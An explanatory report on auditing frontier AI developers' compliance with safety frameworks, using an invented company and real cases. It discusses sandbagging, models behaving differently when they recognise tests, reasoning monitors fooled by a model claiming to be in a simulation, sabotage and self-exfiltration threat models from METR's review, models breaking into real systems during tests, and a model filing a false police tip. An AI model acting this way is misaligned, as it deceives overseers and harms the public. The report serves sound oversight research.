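The sixth step, checking that the tested model is the deployed one, produces the most serious finding at Larkfield. The surest way to check is to compare digital fingerprints. A standard program turns the file of weights into a short string of characters, which changes if even one weight changes. The fingerprint in the log of 25 August does not match the one on the servers that customers use. According to the training records, they differ because engineers trained the model for another two weeks after the test. Nobody tested it again, so Larkfield has broken its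 promise to test the final version.

A mismatch is not always a breach, since engineers sometimes compress a model to make it cheaper to run, which also changes the fingerprint. The auditor has to ask what happened between the two versions. For auditors who cannot compare the files directly, Brundage and colleagues suggest statistical signatures. In the simplest form, the auditor would ask both models the same questions many times and check whether the patterns of answers match.

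### Approvals, weights and past incidents

In the seventh step, the auditor reads the approvals, the exceptions and the dissent. Larkfield's head of testing signed the release checklist on 14 September, but the board committee did not sign until 17 September, two days after the launch. The committee's minutes record the 48% score but not the tester's objection. The auditor also finds an exception that lets the pharmaceutical company use Lark 3 without the filter. A sales manager approved it with no end date, although the framework allows no exceptions.

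Approvals are easier to check when the rules state clearly who must approve what. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate governing body, must both approve a risk report in certain cases. One such case is when the decision to go ahead relies partly on "marginal risk", the risk a model adds to what other companies' models already pose. An auditor can check whether the report makes this comparison and, if it does, whether both bodies approved the report.

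An auditor who had only documents would have to guess at much of this. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, told Krywko that an auditor with a million documents gets as little done as one with none. "These auditors need access to people, primarily," he said. The tester who objected in August, for example, could explain in ten minutes what an auditor would need days to piece together from message threads.

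Staff may not tell auditors everything they know, however. Homewood and colleagues list several reasons: fear of retaliation, doubt that speaking up will change anything, worry about breaking a confidentiality agreement, and a desire to protect their own pay. They also cite an experiment in which people acted dishonestly as a group when they shared the reward, and note that a launch or a rising company valuation could be such a reward. Anonymous surveys and whistleblower protection should help, as should private interviews, since testers probably won't speak freely with their manager in the room.

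Where no record exists, auditors can ask managers for a signed statement, called a written representation. METR's *Progress Report* (2025) describes a similar "assurance checklist" that OpenAI answered before releasing GPT-5. The answers made METR more confident that its test results were not misleading. A company's statements about itself are weak evidence, but a later auditor can check them if they are specific and in writing.

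In the eighth step, the auditor checks the security of the weights. Larkfield promised that nobody would get access without a colleague's approval, so the auditor takes entries from the access log and asks for the matching approvals. Two are missing, both for an account with permanent access that an engineer set up for convenience. The account still works, although the engineer left in August. The auditor would also read the report on the latest penetration test, in which hired experts try to break in, and check whether staff fixed the weaknesses they found.

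Anthropic's plans for its ASL-3 standard include several controls an auditor could check. Staff would need a hardware key, a stated reason and a colleague's approval to access the model weights, and that access would be temporary. The company also planned to set up fake weights as bait for intruders. With permission, an auditor could access the fake weights and time how long the security team took to respond.

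Finally, the auditor reviews incident tickets, user complaints, reports the company has sent to the authorities, and past audits with their lists of fixes. Comparing the tickets with the official reports could expose an incident that the company should have reported but did not, and comparing past findings with current practice could expose a fix that it never made. At Larkfield, an internal review in March had already found that staff trained the previous model further after its test. A manager marked the problem as solved after adding a reminder to the launch instructions. Staff made the same kind of error again with Lark 3, which suggests that the company needs something stronger than a reminder.

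### Six choices in designing a review

An audit as thorough as Larkfield's is only one option. Homewood and colleagues break the design of a compliance review into six practical questions and suggest a minimalist, a more ambitious and a comprehensive answer to each. The "Big Four" in their answers are the accounting firms Deloitte, EY, KPMG and PwC.

| Question | Minimalist | More ambitious | Comprehensive |
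|---|---|---|---|
| Who conducts the review? | A Big Four firm | A Big Four firm and an AI evaluation firm | A Big Four firm and experts in several fields |
| What information do they use? | Structural | Structural and procedural, plus staff interviews | Structural, procedural, operational and technical |
| How do they assess compliance? | Against the framework as written | With a short list of specific controls | With a full list of specific controls |
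| What does the company disclose? | That a review took place | The overall result to the public, a summary to key stakeholders | A summary to the public, detailed results to key stakeholders |
| What does a breach delay? | Nothing | Certain actions, until the company complies in a few key areas | Certain actions, until the company complies in a wider set of key areas |
| When does it happen? | When the company chooses | Every 12 months | Every 12 months |

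What a reviewer could find depends most on which information they examine. Structural sources, such as organisation charts, board minutes and signed statements, describe how a company intends to govern itself. Procedural sources, such as internal reports and approval emails, show how it carries out those intentions. Operational sources, such as interviews, meetings and message threads, show what staff do from day to day. Technical sources include system logs, test results and the reviewer's own tests.

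A minimalist review of Larkfield would have caught the board committee's late signature, because the minutes are a structural source, but it would have missed nearly everything else. The more ambitious version might have uncovered the dropped score if the reviewer had interviewed the right tester. Only the comprehensive version includes the logs and live tests that revealed the wrong fingerprint and the unfiltered bulk service. Homewood and colleagues think leading companies could manage a minimalist or more ambitious review on their first attempt. Judging by this example, a minimalist review would give the public little reason for confidence.

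The choices also depend on one another. If the reviewer sees only structural sources, an evaluation firm can contribute little, and a list of controls may be useless because nobody can check them.

A control is a specific policy, process or technical measure that reduces a risk. To list the controls, the company or a contractor takes an objective implied by a promise in the framework and writes down the measures that should achieve it. Homewood and colleagues give the example of keeping a safety case (a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe) accurate after release. The controls for this objective include naming two people to monitor the safety case, reviewing possible threats every quarter and holding a check-in meeting after each release. The reviewer tests a random selection of the controls and marks each one as implemented or not.

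This is much easier than judging a vague promise, but a company can pass by following an empty routine. For example, a meeting counts as held even if nobody there read the safety case. Larkfield would do better with an automatic control, such as a release system that rejects any weights whose fingerprint is missing from the test log. Homewood and colleagues also consider grading each of the company's processes on a five-level maturity scale, but think this probably goes beyond a compliance review.

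The annual review that Homewood and colleagues propose looks too slow for a company that releases models every few months. If Larkfield's review fell in June, the reviewer would reach Lark 3 nine months after its launch. Homewood and colleagues also considered reviews triggered by a release, which would come when the risk is highest but could become a burden for a company with many models. Brundage and colleagues propose matching the timing of each check to how fast its subject changes. Auditors would examine governance and safety culture once or twice a year, review each major release when it happens, and leave filters and settings to continuous automated monitoring.

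### How a correct finding can mislead

An auditor can get every fact about one model right and still give a false impression of the company. Brundage and colleagues call this an "abstraction error", which means treating a part as if it were the whole, and they describe four kinds.

Auditors might examine only the most visible or best-behaved system. A developer usually runs many at once, including research models, previews for partners, versions adapted for particular customers, and internal tools with wider permissions than the public product. If Larkfield's auditor had looked only at the chatbot, a favourable report would have been accurate but would not have covered the coding agent with no refusals.

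An auditor can also miss later changes in configuration. Engineers can connect a new tool, loosen a filter or send some customers' requests to a different model without changing the weights. Suppose biology students complain in November that Lark 3 refuses their homework questions, and Larkfield relaxes the filter. The fingerprint would still match, but the auditor's October finding about the filter would be out of date. Brundage and colleagues therefore want a certificate to list the conditions it depends on, and to lapse when one of them changes.

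A release can be unsafe even when each of its parts seems safe alone. A model may refuse a dangerous request in a single conversation, yet help with the same project when software splits the work into dozens of harmless-looking steps and gives the model tools to carry them out. Conversely, strong controls around a model with worrying abilities may keep the risk low. The nine steps would not reliably catch an unsafe combination at Larkfield, because Larkfield's framework commits it to testing the model but not the products built around it.

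The last error is to check only the product's security and miss that the model's weights are exposed. A company may protect its public service with passwords, usage limits and abuse monitoring, but leave the servers that store the weights much easier to break into. A thief who copies the weights can run the model without any of the filters, so the service's protections hardly matter. Brundage and colleagues report that at least two frontier developers have already had intellectual property from their AI research stolen.

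### Models, hardware and governance

To avoid these errors, Brundage and colleagues want auditors to assess the whole company, examining its models and systems, computing hardware and governance together. They found that outside assessments up to December 2025 focused much more on technical systems, often just the models, than on how the companies were run.

An auditor examines the model and everything else that shapes what a user gets, such as filters and standing instructions, as well as the protections against theft. The auditor also needs to cover versions still in development and versions with different safeguards for particular customers.

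Safety auditors examine hardware because training and running large models takes a great many chips, which makes a major project hard to hide from someone who knows how many chips the company has and what each was doing. Chip records exposed Larkfield's coding agent. If a company cannot explain a large share of its computing, either it does not fully know what its teams are doing or it is misleading the auditor. Accounting for all of a company's computing is still technically difficult, and Brundage and colleagues expect auditors at the lower assurance levels to take most figures on trust.

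Governance covers who decides what, how the company responds to incidents, and whether staff feel able to object. Examining it also helps the auditor decide how far to trust the other evidence. A test report deserves a closer look if its author's bonus depends on the launch date. At Larkfield, the report of 28 August looked complete until the auditor learned that the head of testing answered to the manager in charge of the launch.

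Auditors who arrive after a release have to reconstruct all this from records and memories, but embedded evaluators could watch some of it happen. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) announced in September that evaluators with access similar to an employee's would follow decisions about how the company builds and deploys models, talk to staff and verify that it keeps its safety commitments. The company acknowledged that month that no standards yet existed for what embedded evaluators should be able to see or how they should report what they find. A month later, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) reported that a team from METR had begun to receive such access.

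## How audits relate to capability evaluations

Developers rely on capability evaluations, which test what a model can do, for much of their evidence that a release is safe. The biological weapons test at Larkfield is one such evaluation. Larkfield's auditor could learn from a server log when staff ran it, but not whether it was a good test. An auditor therefore also needs to know how these evaluations work and how strongly a pass supports the claim that a release is safe.

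### From a threat to a score

*Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), published by the Frontier Model Forum, describes common practice among the industry body's members, which include Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. An assessment starts with a threat model, an account of who might cause severe harm and how. Staff and outside experts turn it into detailed scenarios and look for the steps where most attackers would fail. For example, if the experts believe that untrained people fail to make biological weapons mainly because they lack laboratory skills, the test should measure whether the AI model removes that bottleneck.

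Developers commonly use three designs for capability evaluations. In a relative assessment, staff compare the new model's scores on standard question sets with those of an older model the company has already judged safe. If the new model is weaker on every set, it probably adds no risk. A bottleneck assessment measures the skill attackers are thought to lack, for example by checking whether the model can guide a beginner through a laboratory procedure. In a threat simulation, beginners attempt a safe imitation of a large part of the attack, some with the model and some without, and testers compare their success rates. The simulation gives the most direct evidence but takes the most time and expertise, so companies tend to keep it for models that simpler tests cannot clear.

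In any capability evaluation, a model can fail a task for reasons that have little to do with its ability. It may lack the right tools, or its safety training may make it refuse. Someone who later got around the refusal could still use the ability. Testers therefore use prompting, tools and training to bring out the model's full ability, a practice called elicitation. They may try many prompts, allow repeated attempts, or test a version with little safety training.

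The result is usually a score, which is less exact than it looks. Suppose Larkfield's test had 200 questions and Lark 3 answered 96 correctly, for the reported 48%. If the questions are a random sample of all the questions the testers could have asked, the standard error is √(0.48 × 0.52 / 200), or about 3.5 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval then runs from about 41% to 55%, which includes the 50% threshold. Even 2,000 questions would leave a range of roughly 46% to 50%. The auditor can confirm that the score is below the threshold, but not that Lark 3's underlying ability is. The interval also accounts only for chance in which questions the testers picked, so it would not reveal poor elicitation.

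Someone also has to decide which score counts as dangerous, because frameworks usually describe a threshold in words, such as significant help to people with basic technical training, that don't automatically translate into a percentage. Shanghai AI Lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) could not rule out that most of the models it assessed were in a "yellow zone" of raised biological and chemical risk. A stronger claim would have required detailed threat modelling and deeper tests. An auditor would want the framework to specify in advance whether being unable to rule out a risk counts as crossing the threshold.

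### What an auditor does with an evaluation

A capability evaluation can play three roles in an audit. Its result can trigger a duty, the auditor can examine how staff ran it, and the auditor can run one to gather evidence.

Most frameworks have an "if-then" structure, so the results of capability evaluations trigger duties. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025) describes two thresholds. A model crosses the first, an "enabling capability threshold", when it could enable extreme harm if released without extra safeguards. The company then has to judge whether the model, with safeguards added, meets a separate threshold for acceptable deployment or further training. An auditor checks whether the company recognised that the model had crossed the first threshold and then did what its framework required.

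Some triggers depend on much more than a test score. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) describes a threshold in Anthropic's policy for AI that dramatically speeds up AI progress. The company crosses it when overall progress is, or is expected to be, twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, and AI automation is a plausible cause. Anthropic said in a stock market filing in November 2026 that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra, who works at METR, thinks it already has. Her main evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which she did not work on. It found that progress over the past year had been about twice as fast as over the twelve months before. An auditor would have to decide whether those earlier twelve months count as the policy's baseline. Most of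 the evidence METR found most informative is redacted, so outsiders cannot settle the matter.

The auditor checks whether staff ran the right test, on time, on the right version of the model, and with the elicitation the company had promised. This is possible only if the company's framework contains such promises. Stelling and colleagues gave one framework 0% for evaluation frequency because it set no interval. The company wrote only that it would "typically repeat evaluations as a frontier AI nears or completes training", so an auditor could not call any test late.

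An auditor can also run tests. Larkfield's auditor, for example, sent harmless requests through the bulk service. A test result becomes a compliance finding once the auditor compares it with a criterion, which in that case was the promise to filter every customer conversation.

A later Frontier Model Forum report on outside assessments distinguishes confirmatory assessments from robustness assessments. A confirmatory assessor examines the company's own tests and whether its conclusions follow from them. At Larkfield, that could mean rerunning the August test with the same prompts, asking biologists whether the questions measure a dangerous skill, or checking the reasoning that led from the score to the launch decision. A robustness assessor uses different methods, such as building a new biology test or trying to break the filter as an attacker would.

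Each approach has limits. A rerun can expose a scoring error but will repeat a badly chosen test. Experts who review the design can spot that poor choice but may miss a software fault during the run. An assessor who brings new methods may find a danger nobody had considered, but the result depends heavily on the assessor's skill. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to be free to set their own measures instead of only validating the company's.

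The Forum's report excludes regulatory compliance assessments, so neither of its terms means the same as "compliance audit". Confirmation is closer because it can include checking whether tests met the company's internal requirements. A robustness assessor could find a model dangerous even if the company ran every test it had promised.

### Four combinations of compliance and safety

A release can be compliant or in breach, and it can be safe or unsafe, which gives four combinations. These are four alternative versions of a Larkfield release:

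| | Safe | Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| **Compliant** | Staff test the exact weights they release. The model scores 15%, and outside biologists using other methods agree that it gives beginners no useful help. | The released weights score 40% on a written test. The model can also work out from photographs why an experiment failed. The test does not cover this skill, which is the help beginners most needed. |
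| **In breach** | Staff finish the tests three days late. The results are far below every threshold, and outside biologists agree with them. | Engineers train the model for two more weeks after the test. It gains a dangerous skill, nobody tests it again, and customers can reach it through a service with no filter. |

The late but safe release resembles Anthropic's three-day lapse in 2024. A compliance audit can show whether a release complied (the table's rows), but judging whether it was safe (the columns) requires evidence about what the model can do and how well its safeguards hold.

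A developer can break a testing rule by testing late or by training the model further after the test. When reporting a breach, an auditor may not be able to tell from the paperwork alone which of these left the public in danger. Testing the released weights would help. An unsafe release that complies with the rules is harder to notice, because every document is in order and the model has passed its tests.

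### What a pass assumes about the test

Passing the required evaluations shows that a deployment is safe only if four premises hold: the tests measure the danger, elicitation was adequate, the model behaved during testing as it would in use, and the tested system is the deployed one. If any of these is false, the deployment may still be safe, but the pass does not show that it is.

Capability tests can easily measure something related to a dangerous capability instead of the capability itself. The Frontier Model Forum gives as examples a pathogen test that reflects general knowledge of microbiology and a hacking exercise that rewards skill at puzzles.

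A test can also become too easy to measure a model's capabilities precisely. METR's best-known measure is the time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that a model completes half the time. In March 2026, Cotra reported in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that METR put the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The interval was so wide because few of the test's tasks were still too hard for the model. If a framework had imposed a duty on models with horizons of 24 hours or more, nobody could have said with confidence whether it applied to this one.

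METR has since added longer and more open-ended tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) reported that abilities that matter for AI research are growing fast and becoming harder to measure. Work that needs judgement is especially hard to score, because success is ill-defined or slow to confirm. In one task, models designed new AI evaluations for METR's researchers to assess. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reported that the researchers considered none of the designs useful, although METR rated newer models "borderline above the bar" on such tasks, up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. Matt Putz of METR expects trends on such work to remain hard to establish.

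The units used to measure capability can also mislead. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that moving from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks was much easier for the systems than moving from 30-minute to 5-hour tasks, though both are tenfold increases. A company that sets its warning level at a tenth of its danger level could therefore get much more or much less notice than it expects.

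Capability evaluations can be useful even when their measurements are flawed. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, calculated that plausible errors in the human completion times could shift METR's time horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way, but that their doubling rate changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. Tests can also overstate ability, which makes a finding of low capability more reassuring. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared estimates extrapolated from METR's chart with company data on real work. At an 80% success rate, the estimates were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's.

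These comparisons mostly concern software and research, and they provide little evidence on whether a biology test errs in the same direction. A low score on several different tests is still decent evidence that a model lacks an ability, unlike a score just under the threshold on one test.

The premise about elicitation has a similar weakness, because testers can never show that they found the best possible elicitation method. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) gives an example. Anthropic had found that Claude Opus 4 often made clear errors on tasks needing more than tens of minutes of independent work. METR thought the model might reliably complete many hour-long software tasks with a very expensive set-up, such as one that combines 1,000 attempts by a vote, but Anthropic had not reported results from such set-ups.

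A model might also underperform on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. Anthropic argued that it had trained Opus 4 heavily to perform reliably, which should make sandbagging difficult. It also argued that a model would have few strategic reasons to hide its ability. METR replied that Anthropic had not described the training in enough detail to support the first argument. For example, if the training used mainly short tasks, it might not prevent underperformance on long ones. METR also thought a model with harmful aims could benefit if researchers underestimated it.

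However, elicitation does not have to be perfect if the result leaves a wide enough margin. METR thought the expensive set-up was impractical and that even reliable performance on hour-long tasks would be far below what serious sabotage requires. An auditor can ask how much effort went into elicitation and how much better a determined user might do. Larkfield's score was two points under its threshold, so it had almost no margin.

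### What a pass assumes about the model

*Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) says that safety benchmarks rest on a "silent assumption" that behaviour in a test reliably predicts behaviour in use. That assumption is doubtful if a model can recognise a test and behaves better when it does.

Some models are getting better at recognising tests without mentioning it. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites results from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models. When asked after the interaction, Claude Opus 4.5 identified tests 12.5% of the time and its successor, Opus 4.6, 45.5% of the time. Yet the share of cases in which the model brought up the subject unprompted fell from 11.0% to 2.3%. An auditor who searched the transcripts for remarks about being tested would have concluded that the problem was shrinking.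 (To interpret the 45.5%, one would also need to know how often the model mistakes real work for a test.)

Whether recognising a test changes a model's behaviour is less clear. The same paper cites experiments in which adding or removing a model's written reasoning about being tested changed how often it acted covertly. *SayDo* (2026), a benchmark in which models control robots, includes hazardous tasks that a model should refuse or handle safely. One model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, acted unsafely in 24% of the episodes where its reasoning showed suspicion of a test, and in 39% of the others. Two other models with public weights showed the same pattern. This correlation doesn't establish that suspicion made the models act more safely, because the episodes that looked most like tests may have differed in other ways. In one episode, a model reasoned that it was in a simulated test and that the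 right answer might be to refuse, but carried out the instruction anyway.

The best response to test awareness is to make tests so realistic that models cannot tell them from real use. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) tested whether models would sabotage safety research when working as research assistants in a simulated AI company. It also asked the models to sort its simulated coding sessions from real ones, and all of them did little better than chance. This is good evidence that the tests were realistic to those models on that kind of task, but the study covered only a limited set of scenarios and acknowledged that test awareness still complicated its results. The jump from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 suggests that testers need to repeat the realism check for each new model.

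The last premise, that the tested system is the deployed one, fails whenever a company changes the weights, tools or safeguards after the test. Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate audit conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks. Larkfield's mismatched fingerprint was invented, but Anthropic disclosed a real eleven-month gap in one of its filters. During those months, any assessment that assumed the filter was fully working described a safer system than the one in use.

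*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) points out that third-party evaluations often take place because a public release is coming, so they can miss models deployed only for internal use. METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) describes periodic assessments of a whole company as much more promising for risks from misaligned AI than assessments of one model at its public release.

Companies can reasonably argue that they need not repeat every test after every small change. If a version with fewer restrictions and the same tools cannot do something dangerous, the restricted public version probably cannot either. A company can also argue that earlier findings apply to a new model because it is similar to the one already assessed. Anthropic wrote its sabotage report mainly about Opus 4 and extended the conclusion to Opus 4.1, and METR agreed after seeing confidential details of how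 the two differed. This argument depends on the company describing the differences accurately, which an auditor can check against the training records.

### METR's review of the pilot sabotage report

*Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) and METR's review of it offer an unusually detailed public example of an outsider examining these premises. The report assessed whether Anthropic's models might act on their own, against the company's intentions, in ways that contributed substantially to a later catastrophe, and concluded that the risk was "very low, but not fully negligible". Anthropic wrote it as practice for obligations it might later have under its safety policy. METR was therefore judging an argument, not compliance with a rule, and its work was mostly confirmatory in the Forum's sense.

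The argument covered nine routes to catastrophe, including a model sabotaging safety research, poisoning the training data of later models, and copying itself out of the company to operate independently. Anthropic also claimed more generally that Opus 4 was unreliable on highly complex tasks, could not reliably hide its reasoning or cover its tracks on such tasks, and was unlikely to have dangerous goals that persisted across conversations.

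METR began its formal review on 20 August 2025 and published it on 28 October. It saw the unredacted report, the internal critique, the evidence on the autonomy threshold and sample data from Anthropic's tests of the model's behaviour. It could question staff in a shared chat channel and on calls, and had permission to speak to Apollo Research, which had tested an early version of Opus 4. METR also used its own earlier measurements of Claude models' time horizons.

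Anthropic completed an assurance checklist like the one OpenAI had answered for GPT-5. One item was that nobody had trained the model in a way that would quietly reduce its measured ability in the areas the thresholds cover. Another was that METR's access was good enough to get performance close to the best Anthropic had seen internally. METR then asked for more detail on five subjects:

- how accurate Anthropic's automated monitors were
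- a "deceptive AI" persona that had appeared in early versions of the model
- how much more effective computing power had gone into Opus 4 than into earlier models
- whether training had put pressure on the model's written reasoning
- whether any employee had blown the whistle about the report or the work behind it

METR agreed that the risk from Opus 4 and 4.1 was low and agreed with Anthropic's conclusion on each of the nine routes. It accepted the claim about unreliability and mostly accepted the other two. It also judged the redactions in the public version reasonable. An earlier draft of the review listed 6 significant and 17 minor issues. After Anthropic revised its report, the final review listed 3 significant and 9 minor issues, none serious enough to overturn the conclusion.

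One significant disagreement between Anthropic and METR was about hidden motives. Anthropic thought Opus 4 could hardly pursue a deceptive plan without showing signs of it in its written reasoning. METR thought a model might pursue a bad aim by something like instinct and never write it down, especially if training had discouraged it from writing such thoughts.

Anthropic's argument relied heavily on behavioural tests, and METR objected that training might have taught Opus 4 to recognise tests without reasoning about them in words. If so, its good behaviour in them would be weaker evidence than Anthropic claimed. METR also said Anthropic had not explained how it judged the difficulty of certain kinds of sabotage. For example, poisoning training data might be simple enough for a model like Opus 4 if there were no adequate precautions.

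Some of the minor issues also concerned how well tests would catch a subtle problem. Anthropic cited trials in which auditors found misbehaviour that researchers had deliberately trained into a model. METR did not find these trials convincing, because the behaviour was broad, common and easy to trigger. It recommended that Anthropic keep better records of incidents, test its monitors against known bad behaviour, and measure how well its models could distinguish tests from real use.

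METR still agreed with the overall conclusion, largely because of experience with earlier models and the limited abilities of Opus 4. These reasons become weaker as models improve. METR advised Anthropic to develop ways to set an upper limit on the abilities of models that can do tasks lasting tens or hundreds of hours. By March 2026, METR's estimate of the task length Opus 4.6 could handle was already about 12 hours. METR has continued to review such reports, including the one on Claude Opus 4.6 in March 2026 (METR, 2026).

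METR could not check everything it relied on. Anthropic's estimates of effective computing power helped show that Opus 4 was not dramatically more capable than its predecessor. Anthropic shared these estimates and some of the method behind them, but METR could not directly verify the figures. METR also did not test the monitors itself. It considered using its own collection of examples of bad behaviour, but decided that they did not match what the monitors were designed to detect.

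To check the answers on the checklist, METR asked to interview employees who had not seen those answers. Anthropic put out an open call for volunteers and let METR contact them and other staff privately. By publication, METR had managed to interview one person, whose account was not substantially different. METR had to take many other statements on trust, and a company determined to mislead it probably could have.

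The checklist did expose one mistake in the evidence Anthropic was using to argue that Opus 4 could not hide its intentions. Anthropic had first answered that training put negligible pressure on the model's written reasoning. When METR, an outside organization, asked for details, Anthropic looked again, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report.

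## How likely an audit is to catch a breach

METR's questions exposed one mistake in Anthropic's evidence, but one success does not show how often such questions work. Estimating that would also require counting the mistakes that reviewers missed, and nobody has done this for compliance audits of frontier developers. It is still possible to work out what the detection rate depends on and borrow some evidence from finance, where researchers have found indirect ways to count frauds that nobody caught.

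Four quantities describe how well an audit detects breaches. Coverage is the share of a company's deployments that the auditor examines. Sensitivity is the chance that the audit reports a breach when there is one, and the false alarm rate is the chance that it reports one when there is none. Delay is the time from the start of a breach until someone who can act on it finds out.

### Sampling deployments

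Suppose a developer has several hundred deployments, counting internal tools and versions adapted for particular customers. An auditor has time to examine n of them, picked at random. Let p be the share of deployments in breach, and s the chance that the auditor recognises a breach when examining one. Each pick then exposes a breach with probability ps and fails to do so with probability 1 − ps. If the picks are independent, all n of them fail with probability (1 − ps)^n, so the chance of finding at least one breach is:

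1 − (1 − ps)^n

If 5% of deployments are in breach and the auditor examines 20 without ever missing one, the chance is 1 − 0.95^20, or about 64%. If the auditor recognises only half of the breaches, it falls to 1 − 0.975^20, or about 40%. To have a 95% chance of finding something, the first auditor would need to examine 59 deployments and the second 119. (The odds are slightly better in a small company, because the auditor does not pick the same deployment twice. With 5 breaches among exactly 100 deployments, the 64% becomes 68%.)

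Finding no breaches in a sample of 20 deployments is weak evidence of compliance. Even an auditor who never misses a breach could conclude with 95% confidence only that at most about 14% of all deployments are in breach. If one deployment in a thousand is in breach, that auditor would need to sample about 3,000 to have a 95% chance of finding one.

The formula assumes that auditors miss breaches only by chance, so it often overstates the likelihood of detection. Suppose the auditor's method cannot detect half of the possible kinds of breach, and all the breaches at any one company are of the same kind. The chance of finding one in a sample of 20 is then either 64% or zero, which averages 32%. A larger sample cannot raise that average above 50%, so adding a second method would help more than enlarging the sample.

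The formula also covers only the deployments on the auditor's list. Larkfield's coding agent was missing from the company's register, so an auditor working from the register would not have found it even by examining every entry.

In a similar case, Anthropic disclosed on 30 July 2026 that several of its models had broken into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reported that a misunderstanding with a testing partner had left the test environment connected to the internet. Anthropic had found three incidents by searching about 141,000 transcripts of tests in which it believed a model could have got online. In a follow-up assessment in September, it explained that this search had missed a set of transcripts from other tests with internet access. Staff noticed these transcripts in August while preparing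 files for METR, and found in them a fourth incident, from January, which no reading of the original 141,000 could have uncovered.

Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan looked for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and flagged 9.2 million transcripts, which Claude reviewed. The wider search found the same four incidents and no others of similar or worse severity.

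An auditor with software like this can check every transcript instead of a sample, which is an advantage over auditors in most other industries. But checking every transcript does not guarantee catching most incidents. Finding four incidents out of four is statistically compatible with a scan that catches only about half of them. Anthropic also knew about those four before it ran the scan, so they are an easier test than incidents nobody has noticed.

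Anthropic also checked which of its monitors would have caught the three incidents it had studied in depth. The cybersecurity filters on a newer model, Claude Fable 5, would have blocked all three. The filters that stop dangerous autonomous actions in products such as Claude Code would have blocked two, but with only three cases, their true block rate could be anywhere from about 9% to 99%.

A third kind of monitor reads a model's written reasoning afterwards. It missed the most serious incident, in which Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software library. The model had repeatedly written that it was in a simulation, and the monitor accepted this. An auditor relying on such a monitor would probably miss similar breaches, however many transcripts the monitor read.

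### What a clean report is worth

How far an audit report should change readers' minds depends on how likely a breach was to begin with. Suppose that 20% of releases involve a breach, and that an audit catches 60% of breaches but wrongly flags 10% of releases that have none. These figures are illustrative, since nobody has measured any of them for frontier AI.

Out of 100 such releases, 20 are in breach. The audit reports a breach in 12 of these and misses the other 8. It also wrongly reports a breach in 8 of the 80 compliant releases and clears the other 72. Of the 80 releases it clears, 8 are in breach, so a clean report lowers the estimated chance of a breach from 20% to 10%. Of the 20 releases it reports, 12 are in breach, so an adverse report raises the estimated chance to 60%.

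Changing one input at a time shows which parts of the audit matter for which kind of report:

| Chance of breach before the audit | Sensitivity | False alarm rate | Chance after a clean report | Chance after an adverse report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 60% | 10% | 10% | 60% |
| 20% | 90% | 10% | 3% | 69% |
| 20% | 60% | 1% | 9% | 94% |
| 20% | 20% | 10% | 18% | 33% |
| 50% | 60% | 10% | 31% | 86% |

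Higher sensitivity mainly makes clean reports more reassuring, and fewer false alarms mainly make adverse reports more convincing. The fourth row could describe an audit based on little more than signed statements and organisation charts. A company could still announce that it had passed such an audit, even though a clean report lowers the estimated chance of a breach by only two percentage points.

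False alarms in a compliance audit usually come from misunderstandings. An auditor may read an ambiguous promise more strictly than the company meant it, or mistake a compressed copy of a model for a retrained one because the fingerprints differ. The company has a strong incentive to point out such errors before the report is final, so published findings should contain fewer of them than drafts. Nobody at the company has the same incentive to tell the auditor about a breach that the draft missed. Pressure from the company can also remove correct findings, which lowers the audit's sensitivity.

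When breaches are very rare, even a low false alarm rate can produce far more false reports than true ones. If the review of Anthropic's 9.2 million flagged transcripts had wrongly reported one in a thousand, staff would have had to check about 9,200 false reports alongside the four real incidents.

### How long a breach lasts before anyone finds it

If an auditor visits once a year and breaches are equally likely to begin on any day, a breach will go unreported for six months on average, provided the auditor always finds it at the next visit and reports it at once. If each visit has only a 60% chance of finding the breach, independently of earlier visits, the average delay rises to 14 months, because some breaches go unnoticed through two or three audits. Quarterly visits with the same 60% chance would cut the average to three and a half months.

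Many breaches also end before the auditor arrives. A filter that is off for three months has a one in four chance of being off on the day of a yearly visit. Once a breach has ended, the auditor can find it only if the company has kept the logs, so a rule about how long to keep them may help detection as much as an extra visit. Anthropic's January incident went undetected for about seven months and was found only because the transcripts still existed.

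### The false tip in Philadelphia

A smaller incident occurred at Anthropic at 11:27 p.m. on 18 July 2026, when the model Claude Haiku 4.5 sent the Philadelphia police a made-up tip about an unsolved murder. According to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), its task was to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly selected web pages, one of which had a police tip form. The model wrote that it remembered seeing someone who matched the description near the street named on the page, but Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) points out that the page contained no description.

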